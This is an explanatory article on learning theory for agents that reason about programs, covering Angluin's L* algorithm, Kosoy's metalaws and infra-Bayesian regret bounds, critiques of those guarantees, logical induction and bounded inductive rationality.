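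*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oxford, presents a variant that needs fewer queries because it does not add every beginning of a counterexample. It replaces a beginning of the string with the row that the proposed automaton treats as equivalent, and checks whether the program's answer changes. Each check halves the part of the string left to search, so it takes about log₂ m queries to find a letter where the automaton goes wrong. The total is at most n²(1 + k) + n log₂ m membership queries. For 100 states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 1,000 letters, this comes to about 31,000.

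The method extends to tree automata. Björklund and colleagues describe a version in which the rows are expressions and the columns are larger expressions with a gap, such as "1 + (gap)". Its running time is polynomial in the number of states and the size of the largest counterexample, as long as no operation takes more than a fixed number of arguments. Such a learner could find the two tables for remainders modulo 3 from the outputs of expressions.

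*Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) reports that Angluin proved no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all regular languages from membership queries alone or from equivalence queries alone. To see why membership queries are not enough, suppose a program answers yes to only one 20-bit string, its password. An automaton with 22 states can describe the program, but a learner that tries one string after another may need 1,048,575 attempts before it knows the password. With an equivalence query, the learner can propose an automaton that always answers no, and the counterexample must be the password.

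### Using program runs as queries

An agent with an envelope can make membership queries itself by running the program on the input in question, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out. Equivalence queries are harder, because no finite number of runs can confirm that an automaton matches the program on every input.

Random tests can take their place. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that a learner can test each proposal on random inputs and treat any failure as a counterexample. If the proposal passes every test, the learner accepts it. The result is only approximately correct. The learner chooses a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable probability δ of ending up with a worse one. For its i-th proposal it then needs

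q = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉

tests, where the brackets mean rounding up. A proposal that is wrong on a share ε or more of the inputs passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). With the formula's value of q, this is no more than δ/2^i. The probabilities of accepting a bad proposal at any stage then add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, which never exceeds δ.

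With ε and δ both at 1%, the learner needs 530 tests for its first proposal, 1,154 for its tenth and 7,392 for its hundredth. For an automaton with 100 states, the tests could total about 396,000 runs, compared with 31,000 for membership queries. The learner would need fewer in practice because it stops testing a proposal when it fails. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) calculates the same kind of total and finds that it grows with the square of the number of states. This is a reason to prefer algorithms that make few wrong proposals. According to *Model Learning* (2019), a survey, Angluin's original algorithm normally makes more membership queries than its successors and so makes fewer wrong proposals.

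The test inputs have to be random. The agent cannot reuse its earlier runs as tests, because L* constructs each proposal to fit them. In the example with i and d, the first proposal agreed with all five runs made so far, yet it is wrong on about a third of long strings. A fixed list of tests doesn't work either, since all the errors might lie outside it. If the agent checks P2 on the numbers from 1 to 530, it learns nothing about a mistake that starts at 531. When the agent draws inputs at random, the chance that a test finds an error depends only on how common the errors are.

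The guarantee therefore depends on the distribution that the agent draws from. Suppose it tests P2 on random numbers below one trillion, but the machine then shows it only primes. About 3.8% of the numbers in that range are prime, so if the 1% that P2 is allowed to get wrong were all primes, P2 would be wrong on more than a quarter of the numbers the agent meets. Random tests are also poor at finding rare exceptions, and would almost certainly miss a 20-bit password. This is consistent with the theorem, because a program that always answers "no" is wrong on only about one string in a million. That low error rate doesn't help an agent whose reward depends on the password.

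*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also describes a protocol without random tests. The agent answers a series of questions about program outputs using its current automaton, and learns the correct answer after each one. Any question it gets wrong serves as a counterexample. Since learning an automaton with n states takes at most n proposals, the agent makes at most n − 1 mistakes, regardless of how many questions there are or who chooses them. (Angluin credits Nick Littlestone with showing how closely equivalence queries and prediction errors are related.) If each mistake causes a fixed loss, the total loss is also limited. But the agent gets counterexamples only by making real mistakes, and it never learns whether it has made its last mistake.

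All these results assume that some finite automaton matches the program exactly. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) considers the case where none does, using a related algorithm with random tests. The algorithm can still run as long as membership queries have answers, but it may never stop, so the paper sets a maximum number of rounds. Metacognitive agents would often face this case, because many programs do not follow any finite automaton. An automaton from L* also gives a definite answer for every input, whereas Kosoy's agent needs a learner that finds the regular part of a program's behaviour and leaves the rest open. These theorems do not provide such a learner.

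The query counts also depend on the number of states. L* would need billions of queries to learn the test for divisibility by the first ten primes as one automaton, even though a string machine can describe the test with ten small parts. An open problem listed in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is to find a method whose query count grows instead with the length of the string machine's description.

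### Is there always more to learn?

An agent that keeps learning patterns might eventually find all of them. The halting problem guarantees that there will always be outputs it cannot predict, but those outputs might have no further structure to discover. Kosoy suspects that mathematics always has more patterns to discover, and she has tried to formulate this as a theorem.

Her first idea was that for every true hypothesis about programs, there is a narrower true hypothesis that determines at least one more output. This is correct but uninteresting, because the agent can always run another program and add the output to its hypothesis, which is just memorising.

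Memorising can also meet the next requirement she considered, which was that the narrower hypothesis settle infinitely many more outputs. For example, there are infinitely many programs of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, return 0; otherwise do something else", one for each way of completing the last part. If the agent's hypothesis already covers how "if" works, memorising the single fact that 2 + 2 = 4 settles all their outputs.

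Kosoy's third version requires a narrower true hypothesis that the agent could not reach by adding finitely many observed outputs to its current hypothesis. Adding an output means either updating every distribution in the credal set or discarding those that gave the output too low a probability. The programs that begin with "if 2 + 2 = 4" no longer count as new structure, because one observation settles them all.

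Whether a pattern counts as new therefore depends on what the agent already believes. If its hypothesis leaves the values of all arithmetic expressions open, the two tables for remainders modulo 3 are new, because no finite number of outputs would settle the ones it has not seen. But if it already believes that some three-state automaton gives the remainders, a finite number of outputs will determine which one, and the agent has to look for a deeper pattern. Kosoy thinks it very probable that the true assignment always contains a deeper pattern in this sense, but she has not proved it.

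## What performance guarantee should such an agent meet, and has any been proved?

An agent benefits from learning patterns among programs only if they affect its reward. A performance guarantee, such as a regret bound, makes this criterion precise. In 2019, Kosoy proposed a guarantee for agents with access to an external computer, and has since made it more exact. The theorems proved so far are about infra-Bayesian learners without such a computer.

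### Two kinds of sample

The 2019 proposal, based on the example of P1 and P2, is that an agent should learn to exploit a physical hypothesis H together with a mathematical hypothesis M if it has enough observations for the complexity of H and enough program runs for the complexity of M. Kosoy defines the complexity of a hypothesis with prior probability 2^(−k) as k bits.

Kosoy's requirement is demanding because the two counts are separate. An agent could treat "H and M" as one hypothesis about the world and learn it from the world alone. In the guessing game, that hypothesis has about 1,010 bits, so the agent would need about 1,010 mornings. The requirement allows it about ten mornings and 1,000 runs.

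The agent only has to earn the reward, and it may find a way to do so without learning M itself. The proposal also doesn't specify how fast "enough" may grow with complexity, or how much computation the core may use to choose its runs and study the results.

### Laws and metalaws

A regret bound for such an agent needs hypotheses that cover programs as well as the world. In infra-Bayesianism, a *law* maps each policy to a credal set over histories. It describes what could happen if the agent followed that policy. A *metalaw* maps each policy to a credal set over pairs, each consisting of an output assignment and a history:

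Λ: Π → □(Γ × (A × O)^ω)

Here Π is the set of policies, □ means "credal sets over", and (A × O)^ω is the set of infinite sequences of actions and observations. H and M together form one metalaw. M restricts the output assignments, and H describes how the world depends on them.

Suppose in every round somebody names a new program that returns one bit. The agent bets on the bit and earns 1 if it is right. It can run the program first, which costs 0.1. The metalaw Λ implies that the envelope returns the program's true output and that the bet pays accordingly, but it does not determine which output is more likely.

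If the agent does not run the program, its best option is to toss a coin, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2. Always betting on 1 would guarantee only 0, because the program might return 0. Running the program guarantees 0.9. An agent that already knew every program's output would earn 1.

The metalaw's benchmark is 0.9. The other two numbers are benchmarks for ordinary laws that Kosoy derives from it:

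- The law Λ? ignores program outputs. It drops the output assignment and the agent's exchanges with the envelope, and keeps only what happens in the external world. Under this law the bits are simply unpredictable, so the benchmark is 1/2.
- The law Λ! assumes that the agent knows all outputs. From each credal set it takes the distributions that give the true output assignment the highest probability, and conditions them on that assignment. The benchmark is 1.

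Over 1,000 rounds, two simple agents compare with these benchmarks as follows:

| Agent | Guaranteed reward | Regret for Λ? (benchmark 500) | Regret for Λ (benchmark 900) | Regret for Λ! (benchmark 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses a coin | 500 | 0 | 400 | 500 |
| Runs every program | 900 | −400 | 0 | 100 |

Low regret for Λ? is a weak target, because an agent that never uses its computer can reach it. Low regret for Λ! is usually infeasible, because the agent would have to know the outputs without running the computations. Kosoy remarks that requiring it leads back to agents like AIXI. Low regret for Λ requires the agent to use its computer well, but not to know what it could not have found out.

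The benchmark for Λ therefore depends on the computer. If each run reduced the reward by 0.6, an agent that ran every program would earn only 0.4 per round, and tossing a coin would be the best policy. The benchmark also depends on mathematical patterns. Suppose the metalaw adds that every second program returns the same bit as the one before it. The agent then needs to run only half of the programs, so the benchmark rises to 950, and an agent that still runs all of them has a regret of 50. A regret bound for metalaws would therefore favor agents that learn M.

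Kosoy adds that one could in principle rewrite these requirements as ordinary laws, because a very general theorem allows this for requirements on agents. But the resulting laws would take such a peculiar form that nobody would think of them without starting from metacognitive agents.

### Learning that helps later learning

Some mathematical hypotheses are useful mainly because they help the agent find others. Suppose the agent needs fast equivalents for ten slow programs, and finding each one from scratch takes about 1,000 runs. Suppose it can instead spend 1,000 runs learning that all the equivalents follow one of a few templates, so that 50 bits are enough to specify each one. If finding each equivalent then takes 50 runs, the total falls from about 10,000 runs to 1,500.

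Kosoy has defined a property, recursive metalearning, that requires an agent to benefit from its hypotheses in this way. She presented it in a 2023 talk as a formalisation of recursive self-improvement. In her definition, each hypothesis Θ about programs comes with a prior over narrower hypotheses, the candidates for what to learn next. In the example, this prior favours programs that follow the templates. The agent must satisfy a good enough regret bound for its class of hypotheses, and the class must contain, for each Θ, a "metahypothesis" that lets the agent use Θ's prior in later learning. The metahypothesis may be only moderately more complex than Θ (a polynomial increase, for example), so that an agent that has the resources to learn Θ can also learn how to learn from it.

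The agent has to be able to reason about such priors, so Kosoy represents them by programs that output them. The agent can consider the assertion "the belief that program x outputs is true" even if it hasn't run x yet. This assertion is circular because the belief is about the output assignment, which includes the output of x.

A version of the liar paradox shows the difficulty. Suppose x outputs one of two beliefs, A or B, where A is the belief that x outputs B, and B is the belief that x outputs A. Whichever belief x outputs is false, so no single output assignment makes the assertion true. But the agent can give A and B a probability of 1/2 each. Averaging the two beliefs with these weights gives the same distribution, so this distribution is a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists. The fixed points form a credal set, which Kosoy uses as the meaning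 of the assertion.

She has not specified which regret bound would be good enough, and the definition does not come with an algorithm that satisfies it.

### Regret bounds for learners without a computer

Most of the proved results concern bandits, the simplest kind of repeated decision. In each round the agent chooses an "arm" and sees an outcome. Its choice does not affect its later options, so there are no traps. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has a fixed probability distribution over outcomes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead gives each arm a credal set, and an adversary can pick a different distribution from the set each round.

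In one of her examples, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient each month. The doctor knows the formula that relates the doses to the probability of one symptom, except for a constant specific to this patient. Another symptom comes and goes in ways nobody understands. The benchmark is the best treatment a doctor who knew the constant could choose, assuming the worst about the unpredictable symptom.

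Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeatedly plays the best arm for that hypothesis. If the average outcome fits the hypothesis, the agent earns about the guaranteed reward, which is at least as high as the true hypothesis's guarantee as long as the true one is still in the set. If the average doesn't fit, the agent can shrink the set, which it can do only a limited number of times before little uncertainty is left.

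She proves that over N rounds the regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors, for hypotheses with a certain linear structure. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, and after a million rounds it is about a tenth of what it was after 10,000. If the hypotheses are separated by a large enough gap, the regret grows only with the logarithm of N. The bound gets worse as the number of unknown parameters increases, and also when the constraints barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error about a constraint can then change the worst case a lot. She does not analyze how long the algorithm takes to compute its choices.

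*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much larger class of problems, in which an "arm" can be a whole policy for an episode of several steps and the outcome is everything that happens in the episode. Whether an agent can learn depends on a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward the agent might be losing if the truth is a hypothesis that its observations barely distinguish from its current estimate. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the estimates improve, and the agent can estimate well enough, its regret over T rounds grows more slowly than some power of T below 1. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks too slowly.

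The agent's estimates come from a simulated prediction market in which every hypothesis has a bettor. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits whenever the market's prediction is inconsistent with it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the market's reward estimate is too high. Because the prices keep total wealth constant, no bettor can keep profiting for long, so the predictions must become accurate.

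Appel and Kosoy apply this to episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, in which an adversary partly controls what happens next. Over T episodes, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is smaller when T is large. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could also achieve √T growth.

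They also point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, since each describes only part of the world. An agent with low regret for all of them must earn about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. A similar bound for metalaws would meet the 2019 proposal's requirement. If H and M are both true, the agent would have to earn what "H and M" guarantees, which may be more than H alone guarantees.

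### Learning what to leave open

The agent also needs to predict programs whose behaviour is only partly regular, and the theorems about L* do not cover such programs. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simple version of this problem, in which the learner sees a case and answers with a set of possible labels. The answer is correct if the set contains the label that then appears and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. For instance, a car at rest may stay where it is or start moving slowly, depending on the driver, but it will not be going at full speed a moment later. Predicting only "stays at rest" is overconfident, and predicting "anything could happen" is underconfident.

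Underconfidence is hard to correct because the learner may never find out about it. Suppose one of 1,024 cases always has the label 1, the others can have either 0 or 1, and the learner does not know which case is special. If it has seen only 1s for some case, it must either rule out 0 and risk being wrong when a 0 appears, or allow both labels and risk being wrong without knowing it. Each mistake may eliminate only one hypothesis about which case is special, so an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 1,023 mistakes in about a million rounds. If each of the 1,024 hypotheses instead fixed every label, majority voting would make at most ten mistakes.

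Kosoy proves that for any class of hypotheses with finitely many labels, the smallest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or equals N. Ordinary online learning has no √N case. She gives one algorithm that makes as few mistakes as possible and another that achieves the √N rate. She does not claim that either runs quickly, and the second, as written, keeps a separate weight for every hypothesis consistent with the data, which would be infeasible for the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates for P2. The theorems also assume that the true hypothesis is in the class and that the labels are noiseless.

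### Algorithms that run in reasonable time

Running time matters more for a metacognitive agent than for an ordinary learner. If the core had unlimited computing power, it could run the programs itself and would not need the envelope. A regret bound for metalaws would therefore mean little unless the core's algorithm were efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for one special case of Kosoy's bandits. The arms are the points of one ball, the outcomes are the points of another, and linear equations link each arm to the average outcomes that the adversary can produce. The algorithm's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

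The hard step is choosing an arm, since the agent must find the one whose worst outcome is best. Finding the worst outcome for a given arm is a minimisation problem with a convex structure. Duality, a standard technique, turns it into a maximisation, so the agent can maximise over the arms and the variables this introduces together. The combined problem is not convex, but it has a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints, and a known algorithm solves such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

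Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This case is natural because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Another change is to let the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In both cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find its best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

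*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent that uses infra-Bayesian updating and maximin choice for decisions without lasting consequences. In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher probability of reward also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, and prepares for whichever case is worse, risky or not. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

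| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with the right prior, and much worse when nearly all worlds are safe. It is fast enough to run because the experiments use finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiments do not reproduce the √N behaviour of the theorems.

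None of these results is about an agent with a computer, and there appears to be no published regret bound for metalaws. Kosoy announced none in her posts on the forum LessWrong up to June 2025, and her October 2026 paper with Pathak is about bandits whose arms have credal sets, with no computer for the agent to consult. Çataltepe and Kosoy's theorems on string machines limit the running time of one kind of hypothesis about programs but do not show that an agent can learn such hypotheses. The existing regret bounds also grow with the number of states or unknown parameters, so they would be of little use for hypotheses about all programs unless someone found a much more compact way to describe those hypotheses.

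### Do infra-Bayesian guarantees cover enough of the world?

A regret bound for metalaws would still share any general weakness of infra-Bayesian guarantees. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi, who studied the theory on a training programme for alignment researchers, calls these guarantees "pretty weak", although he thinks they improve on the classical ones.

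His main objection is that an agent can have low regret for every hypothesis in its class and still behave absurdly in a world outside the class. Suppose the agent has a good action and a bad one, whose loss is always 1 higher, and it observes bits that don't depend on its actions. It takes the good action unless the bits so far are 1 at exactly the square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1), in which case it takes the bad one. If all the agent's hypotheses are ordinary finite-state environments, each assigns a long sequence of this kind extremely low probability, so the flaw adds almost nothing to the regret. But the sequence follows a simple rule, and a real environment might well produce it.

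Infra-Bayesianism removes this flaw if the agent has a suitable law. Suppose the agent loses 10 for each 1 it sees, and consider the law "the bits at positions divisible by 4 or 9 are 0, and the others can be anything". An adversary who obeys this law can show a 1 at two-thirds of all positions, which makes the agent lose 6.67 per step on average. If the adversary shows a 1 only at the square-free positions, about 60.8% of the total, the agent loses 6.08 per step from the bits, but the flawed policy also loses 1 per step through its bad actions. Its total loss of 7.08 is greater than 6.67, so the flawed policy has high regret under this law, and an agent that learns the law cannot have the flaw.

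Without that law, the flaw can remain. An adversary who can choose every bit freely would show only 1s, giving the agent a loss of 10 per step. It would have no reason to produce the square-free sequence, so the agent doesn't need to prepare for it. Matolcsi concludes that the agent needs laws that come close to describing every environment it might meet, and he doubts that anyone can say which set of laws would be rich enough and still fit into a realistic agent.

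He illustrates the problem with a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything its laws don't describe. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. If none of its laws allows for so much good luck, the regret bound no longer constrains what it will do, and it may touch the stove. One could add laws that limit the average loss from the rest of the world, but each would need a time frame for the average. If good and bad periods kept getting longer, they would violate any law with a fixed time frame, and the agent could not test a law about its lifetime average in time to benefit.

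Kosoy replied that an agent which touches the stove is exploring, as every learner must, and that chemists' experiments may once have looked equally foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove, and that a change in the weather should not undo what it had learned. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound does not exclude such behaviour, but said that natural algorithms would avoid it. Such algorithms follow the best policy for some hypothesis that is plausible given the data, so they would touch the stove only if that policy included touching it.

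She then looked for a stronger guarantee that would rule out the behaviour, and suggested that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She soon withdrew this, because two hypotheses can both be true and have no optimal policy in common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

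Kosoy is more optimistic than Matolcsi that a rich enough set of hypotheses can be practical. She regards the success of deep learning, in which simple algorithms work well in many different domains, as evidence that a prior can be both rich and tractable. She also points to Turing reinforcement learning, because an agent that represents its hypotheses as programs can consider many more of them. This would help with the square-free sequence, which a short program can print. The agent could include the hypothesis that the bits are the output of this program, and would then have to do well when that hypothesis was true. But that conclusion requires a regret bound for agents that learn about programs, which has not yet been proved.

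## How does this compare with logical induction and other theories of bounded reasoning?

Two other theories of bounded reasoning already have proven guarantees. Logical induction covers what a reasoner should believe about mathematical statements it can't yet prove. Bounded inductive rationality covers which options an agent should choose when it can't work out what they are worth. Neither theory gives the agent a computer to experiment with, and both guarantee good behaviour only in the long run.

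### Prices on mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.75 means the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 75 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a deductive process slowly reveals theorems. By day n, for example, the process might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

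A trader is a program that uses each day's prices to decide how many shares to buy and sell. Traders must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without bound while its possible losses stay below a fixed limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the theorem appears. After that, it is certain to make 50 cents a day, so it exploits the reasoner. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit.

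A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if it never proves either one individually. The trader contributes only the knowledge that the combined price of the two statements was too low.

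Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties of logical inductors by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed:

- The price of each statement settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit, the prices are logically consistent. Theorems have a price of $1, and a statement never costs more than one that it implies.
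- The reasoner learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For large n, the reasoner is nearly certain by day n that the output on input n is one of the three, even if running the program on n would take far longer.
- If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the reasoner gives "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n.

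The theory also covers statements about prices, such as "this statement costs less than 50 cents today". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The theory therefore requires traders' orders to change continuously with the prices, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

### How long the algorithm takes

"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that is a logical inductor. It combines all efficient traders into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving later ones less weight. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These amounts add up to less than $1, so the combined trader can't exploit the prices. If any efficient trader could exploit them, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

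Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They call it "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm goes through traders and candidate prices, and the algorithm searches for prices by brute force. They also prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem, a deadline by which its price will be within a chosen distance of $1. Such a function would solve the halting problem, because one could determine whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the statement's price. The search would eventually find a proof if there was one, and otherwise the price would stay some distance below $1 and eventually miss a deadline.

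*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says the theory lacks usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The logical induction criterion does not limit how long the reasoner may be wrong. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if its prices for the first billion days were replaced with nonsense.

### Kosoy's objections

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that logical induction may be useful for metacognitive agents, but she has four objections to it as it stands. The most basic is that it guarantees good beliefs, whereas she wants a guarantee about how well an agent achieves its goals. In the guessing game, for example, the agent needs to know P1's output on the numbers the machine displays, but the logical induction criterion gives those outputs no priority over other statements.

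She also objects that the guarantees are asymptotic, with no useful rates, and that the reasoner learns from theorems in a fixed order, which she calls "astronomically inefficient". If the machine displays 41,507, a metacognitive agent can run P1 on that number, while a logical inductor has to wait until its deductive process reaches that case. Her third objection is that the theory ignores computational complexity, whereas she ultimately wants algorithms that are feasible to run.

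Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this. They write that their algorithm does not decide what to think about, and that they never intended it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal predictor, which is the basis of AIXI and inspired practical ways of combining many models. They also imagine an agent that consults a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are related and sometimes decides to train it further, but they call this speculative.

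Kosoy's last objection is that a logical inductor does not use what it learns to improve how it learns. It does learn something about its sources, since traders with good records can make larger trades. But it finds new traders by going through a fixed list of all efficient programs, and nothing it learns changes the list. Recursive metalearning, a property Kosoy has defined for metacognitive agents, would require more than this, though no known algorithm has it.

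### What is a rationality criterion for?

Demski had already defended logical induction against similar criticism before Kosoy drew up this list, in the 2019 discussion that led to Turing reinforcement learning. He suggested that Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and was looking for ways to achieve low regret, while he wanted a criterion that captured something he was trying to understand. Kosoy replied that she does both. Logical induction had helped Demski understand how mathematicians can reasonably believe conjectures that nobody has proved. He accepted that logical induction was infeasible and concluded that people must form such beliefs in some other way, which still needs explaining. But he thought it was progress to know what doing the task well would mean.

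Demski also compared logic to prediction. Agents ultimately want reward, yet they learn a lot by predicting observations that carry no reward, and he thought practice at reasoning might help in the same way. Kosoy answered that she can give natural models in which prediction leads to reward but knows of none in which logic does, and that she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

Both later made concessions. Demski said he did not want to argue that an agent is defective if it fails to "respect logic", for example by giving a provable contradiction some probability, and he doubted that he could find a decision problem where such an agent would do badly. He maintained only that a theory without logical reasoning reveals less about capable agents, which presumably do reason logically. Kosoy said that logical induction had influenced her own move from pure Bayesianism towards hypotheses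 that leave some things open, but she doesn't think logic was the important part. This seems right for the guessing game, because the agent learns M from examples and never proves anything.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Their disagreement about *radical probabilism* is harder to settle. On the usual Bayesian account, a rational agent's probabilities change only when it learns a definite proposition. Radical probabilists think other changes can be rational. Demski's example is somebody who sleeps on a question and wakes up with a different, firmer view, but can't name anything they learned. He thinks this can be rational if the person's beliefs meet certain coherence conditions, such as not expecting their own estimates to rise or fall on average.

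Kosoy replied that such a change is equivalent to an ordinary update on hidden evidence, and that her agents get hidden evidence by running programs. In the guessing game, for example, running P changes what the agent expects the machine to show.

Demski agreed that one can describe radical probabilism as Bayesian updating with a side channel, but he still wanted a criterion that doesn't specify the side channel. The criterion for logical inductors meets this requirement because it rules out exploitable beliefs without specifying how the reasoner arrives at its beliefs. It covers many kinds of reasoner, including some that don't learn by running programs and updating on the outputs.

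Kosoy then asked why an agent should care about traders who could exploit it if nobody in its environment can make those trades. She thinks standards for beliefs should follow from standards for achieving goals. Demski granted that this was a weakness of the approach, but argued that arguments about exploitation keep leading to properties that are attractive for other reasons. He said he would welcome a formal connection to more practical criteria.

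He also asked whether a metacognitive agent could imitate any radical probabilist by running that reasoner as a program and trusting its output. Kosoy was fairly sure it could. But she conceded that the agent would need too much data and computation if all its hypotheses were opaque programs like this, so they should combine opaque programs with some explicit structure.

Part of the dispute was about human values. Demski thinks people's preferences legitimately change as they deliberate, so he would model people as radical probabilists. Kosoy can easily imagine that her own values are fixed, apart from how she discounts the future, and she can entertain the idea that philosophical deliberation is largely a show put on for strategic reasons. She said she would be convinced by a theory that had all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and allowed a broader range of goals, but that logical induction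 was not one. Demski agreed, and suggested that a broader theory might contain both infra-Bayesianism and logical induction. Neither of them had worked out such a theory, but it might be a market with separate prices for buying and selling. A reasoner who would buy a share at 30 cents and sell it at 45 would then resemble an agent with a credal set of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45.

### Hypotheses that promise a reward

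Demski has also worked on a criterion about reward, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). The agent faces a series of decisions, each with a finite number of options and a reward between 0 and 1. For each decision, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision. The agent might consider, for example, all hypotheses that a program can compute within some time limit.

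The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without bound.

So the agent can turn down a better offer indefinitely only if it has good evidence that the hypothesis breaks its promises.

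Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on π. In each round, the agent can take either a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, or a fixed sum. Suppose the fixed sum alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount. Since the fixed sum always pays what was promised, after some point the agent's estimate must be at least that sum. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, testing this hypothesis pays 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

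The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 in rounds where the fixed sum is 0.3 and at least 0.6 in rounds where it is 0.6, for an average of at least 0.55. The first condition requires the agent to earn this much. To do so, it must take the digit when the fixed sum is 0.3 and the fixed sum when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This is how Savage's bettor should behave, and the agent learns to do it without computing the digits.

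An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Small allowances ensure that every hypothesis can eventually bid again. The algorithm takes longer than the hypotheses by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Some extra time is unavoidable, because if the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

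Bounded optimality, developed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, looks for the best program in a set of computationally limited programs. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this leaves the designer with the hard problem of finding that program. Their own agents are easier to design, but behave sensibly only in the limit.

### An argument against regret

Oesterheld and colleagues chose not to use regret as a criterion, because it can favour policies that earn less. In one of their examples, the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent chooses the first of two options. The first pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75, but has a regret of 0.25 because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second option has no regret, but earns only 0.25.

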